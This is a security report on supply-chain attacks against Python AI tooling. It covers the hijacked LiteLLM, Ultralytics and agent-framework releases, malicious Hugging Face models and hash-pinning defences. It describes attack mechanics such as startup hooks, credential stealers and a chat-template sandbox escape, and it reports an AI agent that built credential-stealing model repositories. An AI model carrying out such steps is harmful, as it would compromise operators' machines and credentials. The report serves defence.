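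After a model invents a package name, people can spread it by copying files that contain it. In January 2026 the Aikido researcher Charlie Eriksen found `react-codeshift`, a blend of two real npm package names, in a set of 47 AI-written instruction files for coding agents. According to DZone, people copied and adapted those files until the name was in 237 GitHub repositories, and agents tried to install it. Eriksen had registered the name first. A made-up package in a popular model's requirements file could spread the same way when others fine-tune the model and keep the file.

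### How well detectors work

PyPI began a trial of automatic malware scanning in 2020 and stopped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) built a detector with this problem in mind and set it to wrongly flag about 0.1% of harmless packages. They ran it for 37 days on 91,949 PyPI packages, or almost 2,500 a day. It found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day and raised 2.18 false alarms, so slightly more than half of its alerts were correct.

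Malicious uploads are so rare that a small change in the false-positive rate greatly changes the number of false alarms per real find. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the rate for existing tools at 15% to 30% in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*. At 2,500 packages a day, that would mean 375 to 750 false alarms for every two or three real finds.

The live test doesn't show how much malware the detector missed, because nobody examined all the packages it passed. Measuring recall, the share of malicious packages that a detector catches, requires a collection of packages already known to be malicious or harmless. *CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) used 500 malicious and 2,500 harmless packages to test a group of language-model agents that decode hidden code and follow the web addresses in it. The agents had a recall of 98.4% and wrongly flagged two harmless packages, a false-positive rate of 0.08%. At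 PyPI's volume, that rate would again produce about two false alarms a day. The median analysis took 4.5 minutes on one high-end graphics card, so checking every upload would require about eight such cards running around the clock.

CHASE reads only `setup.py`, `__init__.py` and the Python files that `__init__.py` imports. Most malware runs from those files, but CHASE does not read `.pth` startup hooks or code inside model files. It could still detect the instruction that loads a model.

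Recall also falls as attackers change their methods. In *MALGUARD*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained several detectors on malware from 2021 and 2022. One common type, a random forest, caught 82% of malicious packages from that period but only 52% of those from 2024. A detector therefore needs regular retraining, and high recall on one collection is weak evidence that it will catch next year's attacks.

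An operator has far fewer packages to check than PyPI, so it can accept a higher false-positive rate to catch more malware. Montaruli and colleagues tried this with 1,596 packages used by a multinational software company. They set the detector to a false-positive rate of 10%, a hundred times the PyPI setting, and it raised an average of only 1.24 false alarms a day.

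## What happens when a genuine package is hijacked?

The fake packages aimed at model developers usually had signs a careful reader could notice, such as a misspelled name or an unfamiliar owner. But a hijacked package has the right name, project page and index, and only its newest release contains the attacker's code.

PyPI checks the uploader's credentials before accepting a release, but it does not compare the release with the project's public source code. The credentials can be a maintainer's token, which is a long password for programs, or the identity of an automated build workflow that the project has registered. Anyone who steals the token or takes control of the workflow can therefore publish under the package's real name, and pip treats the result as an ordinary upgrade.

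Attackers can use one hijacked package to hijack others. PyPI describes some attackers who break into projects with poorly secured repositories, release workflows or logins, and others who infect developers as they install the latest version of a package. If an infected developer's machine holds a PyPI or GitHub token, the attacker can use it to hijack that developer's packages too.

### Ultralytics, December 2024

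Ultralytics publishes the YOLO family of models, which find objects in images, through the PyPI package `ultralytics`. In December 2024 an attacker opened pull requests (proposed code changes) on the project's GitHub repository from branches whose names contained shell commands. An automated workflow pasted the branch name into a command and ran it. That let the attacker plant files in the project's build cache, and the release workflow later packed them into version 8.3.41.

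The release contained a cryptocurrency miner, which started when a program loaded a YOLO model. It stayed on PyPI for about 12 hours. The maintainers then published 8.3.42 as a safe replacement, but the build process was still contaminated, so that version also contained the miner. It stayed up for about an hour. Two days later the attacker uploaded 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly, using a PyPI token that the project had not revoked.

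A miner is a fairly mild payload because it uses up the victim's processor time, which makes it noticeable. The three hijacks of 2026 targeted credentials instead.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM gives Python programs one interface to language models from many providers. Its proxy server stores an organisation's keys for all those providers in a database. Integrity360, a security company, says LiteLLM is downloaded over 95 million times a month and lists MLflow, DSPy and CrewAI among the AI tools that rely on it as a transitive dependency.

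The attackers, a group known as TeamPCP, got in through Trivy, a scanner that checks software for known security flaws. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without pinning it to a specific version. According to LiteLLM, a compromised copy read the project's long-lived release credentials from environment variables during a scan. The attackers used these credentials to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI on 24 March.

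The two versions had different triggers. Corgea explains that 1.82.7 hid its code in a module of the proxy server, so the code ran only when a program imported that module. Version 1.82.8 added a file, `litellm_init.pth`, that ran the same code whenever Python started. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that the code stole credentials, installed a backdoor and tried to spread through Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines.

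Accounts differ on how long the compromised LiteLLM package was available. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* cites one report of about 40 minutes and an investigation by Google's ADK project that found more than six hours. Snyk gives both a start and an end time, with the first upload at 10:39 UTC and PyPI's quarantine at about 13:38, so about three hours is the best figure to use. The shorter and longer figures may describe a single version, or the installation of a product that depends on LiteLLM.

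People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected. *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from the Turkish university METU, relays the project's explanation that the image pins its dependencies in a `requirements.txt` and did not use the compromised packages.

LiteLLM replaced its credentials, paused releases and rebuilt its release system. The first version from the new system, 1.83.0, came out on 30 March (LiteLLM, *Security Update*, 2026).

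### LiteLLM again, October 2026

*LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the second attack, lists several more safeguards in the new release system. These were a separate repository for releases, signed container images and PyPI's Trusted Publishing, which accepts uploads from a registered workflow so that the project need not store a token. All were in place when an attacker published LiteLLM 1.107.0 through the genuine release system on 21 October.

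In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, the project's final account, Wang (2026) traces the attack to a mistake on 27 May, when a configuration file in a public LiteLLM repository exposed the master key to an internal tool for running coding agents. The staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

The internal tool needed a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes. LiteLLM had given it an unrestricted token that belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. On 10 October the attacker used the master key to enter the tool and copy that token. GitHub treats this kind of token as having already passed two-factor authentication, so the attacker could make even sensitive changes without another check.

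Over the following days the attacker worked towards a release:

1. The attacker added workflows to internal repositories that sent out the secrets available to LiteLLM's build system. These included GitHub tokens for two engineers with maintainer rights.
2. The attacker proposed a change that would make the release workflow fetch its source code from another repository. The release repository had strict approval rules, and the proposal failed.
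3. The attacker used the owner's token to switch those rules off and push the change anyway. The workflow now fetched code from `Berri-AI/litellm`, a lookalike of the genuine `BerriAI/litellm`.
4. The attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that should have prevented the last step. A release normally needs approval from a special account locked to a physical device in the company's office. That week the company wanted to release fixes faster, so it let any two engineers start and approve a release between them. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, but doing so would have left more obvious traces in the logs.

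LiteLLM's real release system then built, signed and published the attacker's code. The signature and recorded origin therefore looked correct, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*. Publisher attestations, which are signed statements of which workflow built a package, would also look correct if an attacker controlled the workflow. Early reports, including Cornelißen's and Park's, gave exposed server logs as the probable source of the tokens. Wang's later account replaces that explanation.

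#### What the release contained

All seven wheels of version 1.107.0 put three extra files in `site-packages`, according to Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*:

- `cook.pth`, a startup hook of 12 bytes that reads `import cook`
- `cook.py`, which steals credentials
- `sitecustomize.py`, a second startup hook, which installs a backdoor

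Both hooks ran even in programs unrelated to LiteLLM. Pip is a Python program, so an operator who ran `pip install` to replace the bad version triggered the code again. LiteLLM told users to delete the files before running pip.

The stealer looked for SSH keys, cloud credentials, build-system secrets, saved browser passwords and the tokens of AI tools. It also read the environment variables of every process it had permission to inspect. If it found the address of a LiteLLM proxy's database, it copied the provider keys stored there. It encrypted everything and sent it to `litellm.dev`, a domain unconnected to the project that had been registered eight days earlier. Only the attacker has the key, so a victim who recorded the network traffic still cannot read what was sent.

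The backdoor worked only on Linux and macOS. Once an hour it read a server's address from a file on GitHub, ran the stealer again, and downloaded and ran whatever code that server supplied. The GitHub account was gone by the next day, which cut off new instructions, but machines that had already contacted the server could have received more malware.

A reviewer who read the source distribution would have found very little sign of the hijack. Singh reports that it contained one added line in `pyproject.toml`, which told the build program to include a folder called `cook`, but the folder was missing. The malicious files were only in the wheels, which pip installs in preference to source distributions. Comparing the release with the project's public code would have revealed the added line, along with four harmless differences that earlier genuine releases share. An automatic check that rejected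 any mismatch would therefore have rejected good versions too.

#### How long it was available

The wheels reached PyPI at 11:39:51 UTC (4:39 a.m. in California). LiteLLM learned of them shortly before 13:00, and they were frozen by 13:23, so version 1.107.0 was available for about 1 hour 43 minutes.

The malicious container images stayed up longer. According to Park, they appeared on Docker Hub and GitHub's container registry at 11:46:56. They came down from GitHub's registry at 13:51 and from Docker Hub at 14:20, because LiteLLM first had to wake the people with access to the Docker account. The attacker's images carried the tag `v1.107.0` as well as `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable`, tags that a project moves to each new release. An operator who started a container from `latest` during that time got the stealer without asking for a new version. The official image had been safe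 in March, but this time the attacker controlled the system that built it.

To contain the attack, LiteLLM locked its public registries and removed every account from its GitHub organisation except one that it was sure of. It then began revoking every token for every internal system and supplier.

The cloud-security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, including those by mirrors and build caches as well as real installations. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the attacker was testing stolen AWS logins within about four and a half hours of the upload, to see which AI models each account could use. Criminals use such accounts to run models at the victim's expense. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote, five days after the release.

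### Microsoft's agent-framework, November 2026

`agent-framework`, Microsoft's package for building AI agents, gets about 41,000 downloads a week. On 17 November, somebody uploaded a malicious version 1.26.1 at 20:35 UTC and another, 1.26.2, at 21:08. Both were gone by 21:30 according to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), or by roughly 21:20 according to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, so the attack lasted between 45 and 55 minutes.

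How the attacker gained access is unknown. Read gives some evidence that the attacker bypassed the normal release process. The GitHub repository has no tag for 1.26.1, and its main branch has no malicious code. The project also normally publishes a wheel, a source distribution and a matching version of a companion package, `agent-framework-core`. Version 1.26.1 was only a wheel and still depended on version 1.26.0 of the companion. This fits a direct upload with a stolen credential, but it doesn't show whose credential it was or how the attacker got it. Microsoft had not publicly explained the access by 22 November, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked*.

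KBY Technologies also reports that the second version appeared after the first had been withdrawn. As with Ultralytics, removing a bad release did not stop the attacker from publishing another. The second version used different file names, so an operator who searched only for the first version's file names would have missed it.

Each version installed a startup hook. The code collected secrets from environment variables, up to 300 other running processes and dozens of credential files, including those that hold Hugging Face tokens. It concentrated on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. On an Azure machine, it requested temporary keys from the local metadata service for 12 kinds of resource, including storage, the key vault and Azure's machine-learning services. Version 1.26.2 added a way to obtain Azure access from GitHub's build machines even if the project stores no Azure password there.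 Applications that used the package kept working normally because the genuine companion package provided the functionality they needed.

The attacker sent the stolen data to a free account at webhook.site, a service for inspecting test web requests. Read found that the account captured at most 50 requests. That probably saved many victims, since the code did not retry or use a second address if sending failed. The October attacker, who had registered a domain, did not have this limit.

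| | Ultralytics, December 2024 | LiteLLM, March 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 | agent-framework, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Shell commands in branch names; later an unrevoked PyPI token | Release credentials read by a compromised scanner | Exposed master key, then three GitHub tokens | Unknown |
| Bad versions | 8.3.41, 8.3.42, 8.3.45, 8.3.46 | 1.82.7, 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 | 1.26.1, 1.26.2 |
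| Time on PyPI | About 12 hours and 1 hour for the first two | About 3 hours | 1 hour 43 minutes | 45 to 55 minutes |
| Trigger | Loading a YOLO model, in the first two | Import; Python startup in 1.82.8 | Python startup | Python startup |
| Aim | Mining cryptocurrency | Credentials, backdoor, spread through Kubernetes | Credentials, provider keys, backdoor | Azure and build-system credentials |
| Removal | Deletion from PyPI, in two rounds | Quarantine by PyPI | Freeze on PyPI, then removal of container images | Removal from PyPI after a second upload |

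The malicious versions on PyPI all stayed up only briefly, but four cases are too few to establish a trend. All four packages are also popular, and security companies watch them closely. A hijacked library with a few hundred users could well stay up longer.

### What a model's requirements file would have installed

In all four cases the malicious code appeared under a new version number, which makes it possible to work out which model packages would have installed it.

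Suppose an operator builds an environment for a model at noon UTC on 21 October 2026, on a clean machine that uses PyPI. The newest genuine version of LiteLLM is 1.106.2. In two of the examples, the model uses DSPy, a library for writing programs around language models. The pinned DSPy release accepts LiteLLM 1.64.0 or any later version.

| Lines in the requirements file | LiteLLM version that pip installs |
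|---|---|
| `litellm` | 1.107.0, malicious |
| `litellm>=1.80` | 1.107.0, malicious |
| `litellm==1.106.2` | 1.106.2 |
| `dspy==3.0.4` | 1.107.0, malicious |
| `dspy==3.0.4` and `litellm==1.106.2` | 1.106.2 |

The file that contains only `dspy==3.0.4` pins every package that the model uses directly, as most guides recommend. MLflow's default list for such a model would look much the same. The file does not list LiteLLM, but pip still installs the malicious version. With `mlflow models serve`, the startup hook then runs before the model has loaded. The operator may only learn afterwards that the model depended on LiteLLM.

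An exact pin can also point at the bad release. A developer who upgraded LiteLLM at noon that day and then logged a model that uses it directly would have saved the line `litellm==1.107.0` in the model's requirements file. Once PyPI has removed that version, builds from the file fail, which is the best available outcome. But if the company's own package mirror kept a copy, builds will keep succeeding and installing the stealer. An operator cleaning up after a hijack therefore needs to search saved models and mirrors as well as running machines.

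Pinning a dependency to an old version keeps its security flaws along with its good code. LiteLLM's users faced this problem within a week. The project advised them to stay on version 1.106.2 or earlier for the time being, and had already scheduled the disclosure of a separate vulnerability for 27 October.

### How likely a build is to catch a bad release

An operator whose requirements allow the newest version depends on timing. Let *n* be the average number of fresh builds a day and *w* the number of hours for which the bad release is available. If builds happen at random times, independently of each other and at the same average rate all day, then:

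```
expected number of affected builds  = n × w / 24
chance of at least one              = 1 - exp(-n × w / 24)
```

The first line holds because the bad release is available for a fraction *w*/24 of the day. The second line comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how many random, independent events occur in an interval. When the expected number is *m*, the chance of no events is exp(-*m*), which is the constant *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power -*m*.

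If a hijacked release is available for three hours, a system that runs two builds a day will have an average of 0.25 affected builds and a 22% chance of at least one. At fifty builds a day, the average rises to 6.25 and the chance to 99.8%. A serving tool that installs dependencies each time a replica starts can easily reach fifty installs a day.

With the documented times on PyPI, the chances of at least one affected build are:

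| Release | *w* in hours | 2 builds a day | 10 builds a day | 50 builds a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent-framework, both versions | 0.75 | 6% | 27% | 79% |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1.72 | 13% | 51% | 97% |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 3 | 22% | 71% | 99.8% |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 | 12 | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The agent-framework row uses Aikido's figure of 45 minutes. Read's times allow for 55 minutes, which would raise the chance at fifty builds a day from 79% to 85%.

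These figures assume that every build requests the newest version from PyPI, that the requirements allow the malicious version, and that no cache or mirror supplies an older copy. They also assume that a hijack has happened, so they don't measure how often hijacks occur. For LiteLLM, a record exists for one year. A service that made two unpinned builds a day throughout 2026 had about a one in three chance of installing malware from either of the two attacks.

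The assumption of random times is the least realistic. The October release was on PyPI from 13:39 to 15:23 German time. A German team that made its two daily builds at random between 9:00 and 17:00 had a 35% chance of an affected build, compared with 13% under the formula. A Californian team with the same habits had no chance of one, because the release was gone by 6:23 in the morning there. Restarts are also not always independent. If fifty replicas start within the same minute, either all or none of them get the bad release, so the operator's risk is closer to that of a single build.

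All the bad releases for which we know how long they were available were gone within a day, so an upload-time filter, which makes the installer ignore very recent releases, would have kept them out of an unpinned build.

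## Has a model's own requirements file been used in an attack?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a confirmed attack through a model's own requirements file. Such a case would need a model whose requirements file led to a malicious package, and a victim who installed from that file.

Malicious packages and code execution through a model's dependency file have both occurred, but separately. Attackers have hijacked or imitated packages that models use, from torchtriton in 2022 to the LiteLLM release that Singh analysed in October 2026. Those packages reached people through ordinary installs of well-known software. Researchers have also shown that a model's dependency file can run code, most directly with CVE-2025-15379, a command-injection flaw in MLflow with no recorded victims.

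### Deep-Live-Cam, September 2026

The closest known case is an attack on Deep-Live-Cam, a face-swapping program written in Python, with 96,600 stars on GitHub. According to SafeDep's *Deep-Live-Cam Supply Chain Attack*, somebody using the maintainer's account changed the project's `requirements.txt` on 8 September 2026. The change rewrote 18 entries so that pip would fetch those packages from source repositories. It also added a line of this form:

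```
requests @ git+<a repository on GitHub>
```

Programs use Requests, one of the most widely used Python libraries, to fetch web pages. Here pip would get the code from the address after the `@`, so the name before it was only a label. The repository belonged to a three-day-old account called `pypls`, and its metadata still linked to the genuine Requests project. The extra line was easy to miss among 18 others that also pointed to repositories. SafeDep considers hiding it a plausible reason for the bulk rewrite, but the change itself doesn't prove that.

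Pip had to build the package from source, which ran its `setup.py`. The second line of that script began with `import sys`, followed by 434 spaces and then the malicious code. In most editors, the code would be visible only after scrolling far to the right. It ran before the script checked the Python version, so a user could see the installation fail and still have the malware. On Windows and macOS, the code downloaded a program that started at every login. The program checked the clipboard about three times a second for Bitcoin, Ethereum, Tron and Solana addresses and replaced any it found with the attacker's.

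The malicious line was on the project's main branch for about 9 hours and 39 minutes. The user fred-cardoso reported it at 01:26 UTC on 9 September, and a commit removed it 11 minutes later. The maintainer then reported changing the account's password and keys, and described unusual access to the account despite two-factor authentication. The attacker could have used a stolen token, an SSH key or a login session. Nobody has established how many people installed the package. Restoring the requirements file did not remove the program or its startup entry from their machines.

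Deep-Live-Cam is an application, not a model package. People download it and run pip themselves, whereas an operator who deploys a model may never see pip run. The attacker also targeted desktop users. The first-stage code quits on Linux, and a clipboard on a model server is unlikely to hold a cryptocurrency address.

Still, pip treats the line the same way no matter who wrote the file. In a model's `requirements.txt`, it would make a serving tool build the attacker's package if the machine had Git installed. Many minimal container images don't include Git. PyPI could not have quarantined the package because it was never on PyPI.

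*Доверие к открытому коду обернулось взломом* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the attack, compares it with ForceMemo, an earlier campaign in which attackers took over developers' accounts and altered files in trusted Python repositories. An attacker who took over a model publisher's Hugging Face account could edit a requirements file just as easily.

### The models that an AI agent built

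On 24 November 2026, JFrog reported an attack that used model repositories. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings. A new Hugging Face account had published `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, a fake model that stole credentials. JFrog is highly confident that it was made by ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive security work, running on GPT-5.4. The agent revealed itself by testing the model on its own machine 14 seconds after the upload. The malware then posted that machine's secrets to Hugging Face, including the agent's API key and a database password. The person directing the agent has not been identified.

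The repository had three ways to run the attacker's code:

- A setting in `config.json` pointed Hugging Face's transformers library to Python files in the repository. The library runs such files if the user loads the model with `trust_remote_code=True`.
- Two pickle files contained the same code. PyTorch 2.6 and later block it by default.
- The chat template, which arranges a conversation into the text that a model reads, tried to break out of the template engine's sandbox. The transformers library blocks this, but servers that render templates without a sandbox do not.

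None of the three was a dependency file. The attacker's code was in the repository each time, and the Python files that ThreatRoundup lists, such as `modeling_evil.py`, needed no outside packages.

Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published `mistral-7b-utterance`. This model had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to inspect, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

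The second model searched for the storage directories, model cache and database settings of what looks like a particular model-serving platform. So at least one attacker was targeting a serving machine but did not use a requirements file. That platform may not install dependencies from models, in which case adding the file would have achieved nothing.

### How many models carry these files?

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many public models come with a requirements file, how many of those files leave versions unpinned, or how many name packages that don't exist. Several studies have looked at related questions.

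*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* covers 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, of which 36,697 (1.74%) contain custom loading code. The share is 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, two smaller platforms. Custom code often needs extra packages, but a model without custom code can also have a requirements file, so these percentages don't show how many repositories have one. The researchers collected the list of files in every repository, and searching those lists for `requirements.txt` would give that number.

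*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the dependency files of 52 open-source language models. It used the models' GitHub repositories and excluded Hugging Face because most models there have no source code to analyse. The paper gives two different counts of projects with a `requirements.txt` or `setup.py`, 30 and 33, both roughly 60% of the total. Of the 33, 25 allowed at least one package version with a known vulnerability.

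The paper does not say how many entries were pinned, but its percentages allow an estimate. Known vulnerabilities affected 19.8% of the exact pins, 28.5% of the looser ranges and 23.2% of all the entries with a version. If *p* is the share of exact pins, then:

```
19.8p + 28.5(1 - p) = 23.2
p = (28.5 - 23.2) / (28.5 - 19.8) = 0.61
```

About three in five of those entries were therefore exact pins. The calculation seems to exclude entries that gave no version, which would make the true share lower. The projects were also well known, with a median of 5,188 GitHub stars, and someone uploading a model to a hub in a hurry may well pin versions less carefully.

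Language models now write some of these files. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) found that several models routinely listed packages without versions when they had to produce a `requirements.txt`. When the models noted versions within the code, 2,998 of 26,691 library uses (11.23%) had a version that had never been published on PyPI. An invented version usually makes the installation fail, and it is less dangerous than an invented package name because only the package's owner can publish the missing version on PyPI.

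Mahon and colleagues measured exposure to vulnerable dependencies across PyPI. Of the packages whose dependencies they could resolve, 4,655 (1.2%) required a version with a known vulnerability somewhere in the dependency tree, and another 141,044 (37%) permitted one. They checked for only 67 vulnerabilities, so a fuller list would raise both numbers. One library, urllib3, accounts for 71% of the packages in the larger group.

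These figures cover accidental flaws in PyPI packages, not malware or models. A version range that permits an old vulnerable release often does no harm, since pip normally picks the newest one, and counts of known vulnerabilities don't measure the risk of a hijacked release. Mahon and colleagues also mention dependencies on nonexistent packages as one reason pip could not resolve many packages, but they don't separate these failures from those with more ordinary causes, such as the wrong version of Python.

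### Why has no case come to light?

Attackers may have easier ways to run code through a model. Rapid7, a security company, found weights files on Hugging Face that installed remote-access malware when a program loaded them. They were pickle files with the extension `.pth`, which PyTorch users give to weights. These files are unrelated to the `.pth` files that Python processes at startup.

Other attackers did not need the model to load. In May 2026 a repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` copied the description of a genuine OpenAI model almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the script installed a password stealer on Windows. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.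 HiddenLayer thinks both numbers were almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the likes came from accounts whose names followed two patterns that looked automatically generated.

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models in GGUF, a common format for running language models on personal computers. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows trojan at the end of the weights file and later changed the chat template so that the model would print the command to unpack the trojan.

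| Attack | Where the attacker put the code | What the victim had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Files found by Rapid7 | Pickled weights | Load the weights |
| `privacy-filter`, May 2026 | Script in the repository | Follow the installation instructions |
| Main GGUF campaign, 2026 | End of the weights file | Run a command that the model printed |
| `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, November 2026 | Python files, pickled weights and chat template | Load the model with an unsafe setting or program |

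In all four cases, using a requirements file would have meant more work for the attacker, who would have had to host a malicious package somewhere. The package would also have run only for people who installed the model's dependencies, and many people who download weights never install them.

This explanation fits attacks on personal computers better than attacks on servers. Hugging Face's Inference Endpoints and SageMaker's framework containers install a model's listed packages by default, so the victim doesn't have to switch on `trust_remote_code`, run a script or follow a chatbot's instructions. To attack those services, a requirements file is about as easy to use as any other method in the table. It should become more attractive as PyTorch and the transformers library block more of the older methods.

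Alternatively, such attacks may have happened without anyone recognising them. The cases in the table partly reflect where security companies look, which is mostly in model files. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* tested four scanners of the kind that Hugging Face uses (ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit) on repositories with custom code. The scanners reported nothing in the Python code that runs when a model loads. That code may have contained no malware, but according to the study, these tools mainly examine saved model files. Bandit, a general checker for insecure Python, flagged something in 2,824 of the 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, mostly minor faults. A scanner that mostly skips the Python files beside a model is unlikely to check the packages named in a requirements file.

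Even when someone finds the malicious package, the public record may not mention the model. A typical malware record gives the package's name and what its code does, but not how each victim came to install it. If a model's requirements file had led a few operators to install a typosquat, the record could look the same as for any other typosquat.

The operators might not be able to tell either. Pip prints what it installs, and for a package from a direct address it also saves that address in a file called `direct_url.json` in the environment. Poor logging is a plausible part of this explanation, but it is unknown how many operators keep these records after a container shuts down.

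The first explanation has better evidence because it is based on what attackers chose, including one who was looking for a serving platform. It is probably the main reason for the lack of reported attacks. But it doesn't rule out such attacks, since the searches so far would have missed many of them.

A more direct test would take little effort. Model repositories on Hugging Face keep their old versions, so a researcher could extract every package name and address that has ever appeared in a requirements file there and compare them with OSV's records of malicious packages. Repositories that Hugging Face has disabled would be missing unless the company ran the search itself. The researcher would still need to check each match, because the uploader may have mistyped a package's name.

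## What do lockfiles and hash pinning protect against?

Attackers who hijacked packages in 2024 and 2026 released the malware under new version numbers, and the fake `torchtriton` came from a different index than the real one. A requirements file can keep out both kinds of package if it specifies precisely enough which files to install. Its protection depends on how much of the dependency tree it covers and whether it identifies packages by version number or by content.

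### One list, written four ways

The scikit-learn model from MLflow's documentation is a convenient example because it has only six dependencies if we leave out MLflow itself. The model uses scikit-learn and cloudpickle directly, and scikit-learn needs four more packages.

The loosest list contains only names:

```
scikit-learn
cloudpickle
```

Pip installs the newest suitable version of each of the six packages. An attacker who can publish a release of any one of them gets code onto every machine that builds the environment while that release is available.

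Direct pins fix the versions of the listed packages:

```
scikit-learn==1.3.2
cloudpickle==3.0.0
```

If a requirements file pins only scikit-learn, pip ignores a malicious new release of scikit-learn. But an attacker can still publish a malicious release of numpy, scipy, joblib or threadpoolctl, and pip can install it if it fits the version limits that scikit-learn sets. Similarly, if a model's requirements file had pinned only DSPy, which depends on LiteLLM, pip would have installed the malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026.

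A full lock pins the transitive dependencies too:

```
cloudpickle==3.0.0
joblib==1.3.2
numpy==1.24.3
scikit-learn==1.3.2
scipy==1.11.4
threadpoolctl==3.2.0
```

Now pip won't install a new version, so the attacker has to supply a different file under one of these names and version numbers. Anyone who controls the index or a mirror can do that, as can anyone who uploads a matching version to another index that pip also searches. A version often consists of several files, one for each platform, and some indexes let a project add files to an old version. On such an index, an attacker who had taken over the numpy project could add a wheel to version 1.24.3 that pip would choose over the original.

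A lock with hashes also identifies the files themselves:

```
scikit-learn==1.3.2 \
    --hash=sha256:<hash of the Linux wheel> \
    --hash=sha256:<hash of the macOS wheel>
cloudpickle==3.0.0 \
    --hash=sha256:<hash of the wheel>
numpy==1.24.3 \
    --hash=sha256:<hash of the Linux wheel> \
    --hash=sha256:<hash of the macOS wheel>
# and the same for scipy, joblib and threadpoolctl
```

Pip computes a SHA-256 hash from every byte of each file it downloads and stops if the hash isn't on the list. SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible values, so an attacker who tried a trillion files a second would need more than 10^57 years on average to find a match. It is far easier to change the list, or to get a malicious file's hash included when someone writes it.

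### How pip checks hashes

According to *Secure installs*, a guide from the Python Packaging Authority, which maintains pip, adding `--hash` to any requirement turns on hash-checking mode for the whole run. Every package, including transitive dependencies, then needs a hash. Each requirement must also give an exact version, a URL or a file path, because a looser one would fail as soon as a new release matched it.

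If someone added hashes only to the two direct pins above, the installation would fail when pip reached numpy. According to PyPA, pip rejects partly hashed files because an attacker needs only one unhashed entry to insert malicious code.

When a serving tool runs plain `pip install -r requirements.txt`, pip automatically checks any hashes the publisher has supplied. If the file has no hashes, pip skips the check unless the operator adds `--require-hashes`. Without that option, an attacker who can edit the file can turn the check off by deleting every hash.

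Pip's hash-checking mode doesn't accept Git addresses or local directories. The malicious line in Deep-Live-Cam's requirements file was a Git address, so pip would have stopped the installation if the attacker had left hashes on the other lines. Pip 26.2 added a `--no-require-hashes` option for people who need to mix hashed packages with Git addresses. With that option, pip checks only the entries that have hashes.

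An entry can have several hashes because numpy for Linux and numpy for macOS are different files, and pip accepts any file that matches one of them. Running pip with `--require-hashes` on an unhashed list is a quick way to collect hashes, since pip shows the hash of each package it fetches. But pip fetches only the file it selects for that machine, so a requirements file made this way on a Mac will probably fail on a Linux server. The `pip-compile` command, from the separate pip-tools project, can generate hashes for all the platforms.

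PyPI includes a hash in each download link, and pip uses the hash to detect corrupted downloads. These hashes don't satisfy pip's hash-checking mode, because whoever controls the index could change both the file and the link. Similarly, hashes that a developer copies from PyPI into a requirements file are correct only if PyPI was offering the right file when the developer copied them.

Pip also rejects `--hash` entries that use older algorithms such as MD5 and SHA-1, for which researchers have built pairs of different files with the same hash. To support old requirements files, it makes one exception and accepts an MD5 hash at the end of a URL. A malicious publisher could in principle create two archives with the same MD5 hash, let an operator review the harmless one, and then replace it with the harmful one at the same URL.

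### Hash checking doesn't cover build tools

When pip installs a source distribution, it checks the hash of the archive but not the hashes of the packages it downloads into a temporary environment for the build.

Veracode's *Devious Python Build Requirements* (2024) shows how hard build dependencies are to notice. In its test, pip built the `cryptography` library from source. Pip installed six packages in a temporary environment for the build, including setuptools and setuptools-rust, and then deleted that environment. Afterwards, the list of installed packages showed only two of the six, cffi and pycparser, which `cryptography` also needs when it runs.

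Most lockfile tools had the same gap at the time. Poetry, Pipenv and PDM, three popular Python project managers, all left build dependencies out of their lockfiles. `pip-compile` could include them with the `--all-build-deps` option, but not their own build dependencies. The omission is avoidable, since Cargo, the package manager for Rust, does record build dependencies. Veracode attributes it to the extra time needed to resolve them. Pip's hash check also misses build dependencies that some older Python packages list in a setting called `setup_requires`, because setuptools downloads those itself.

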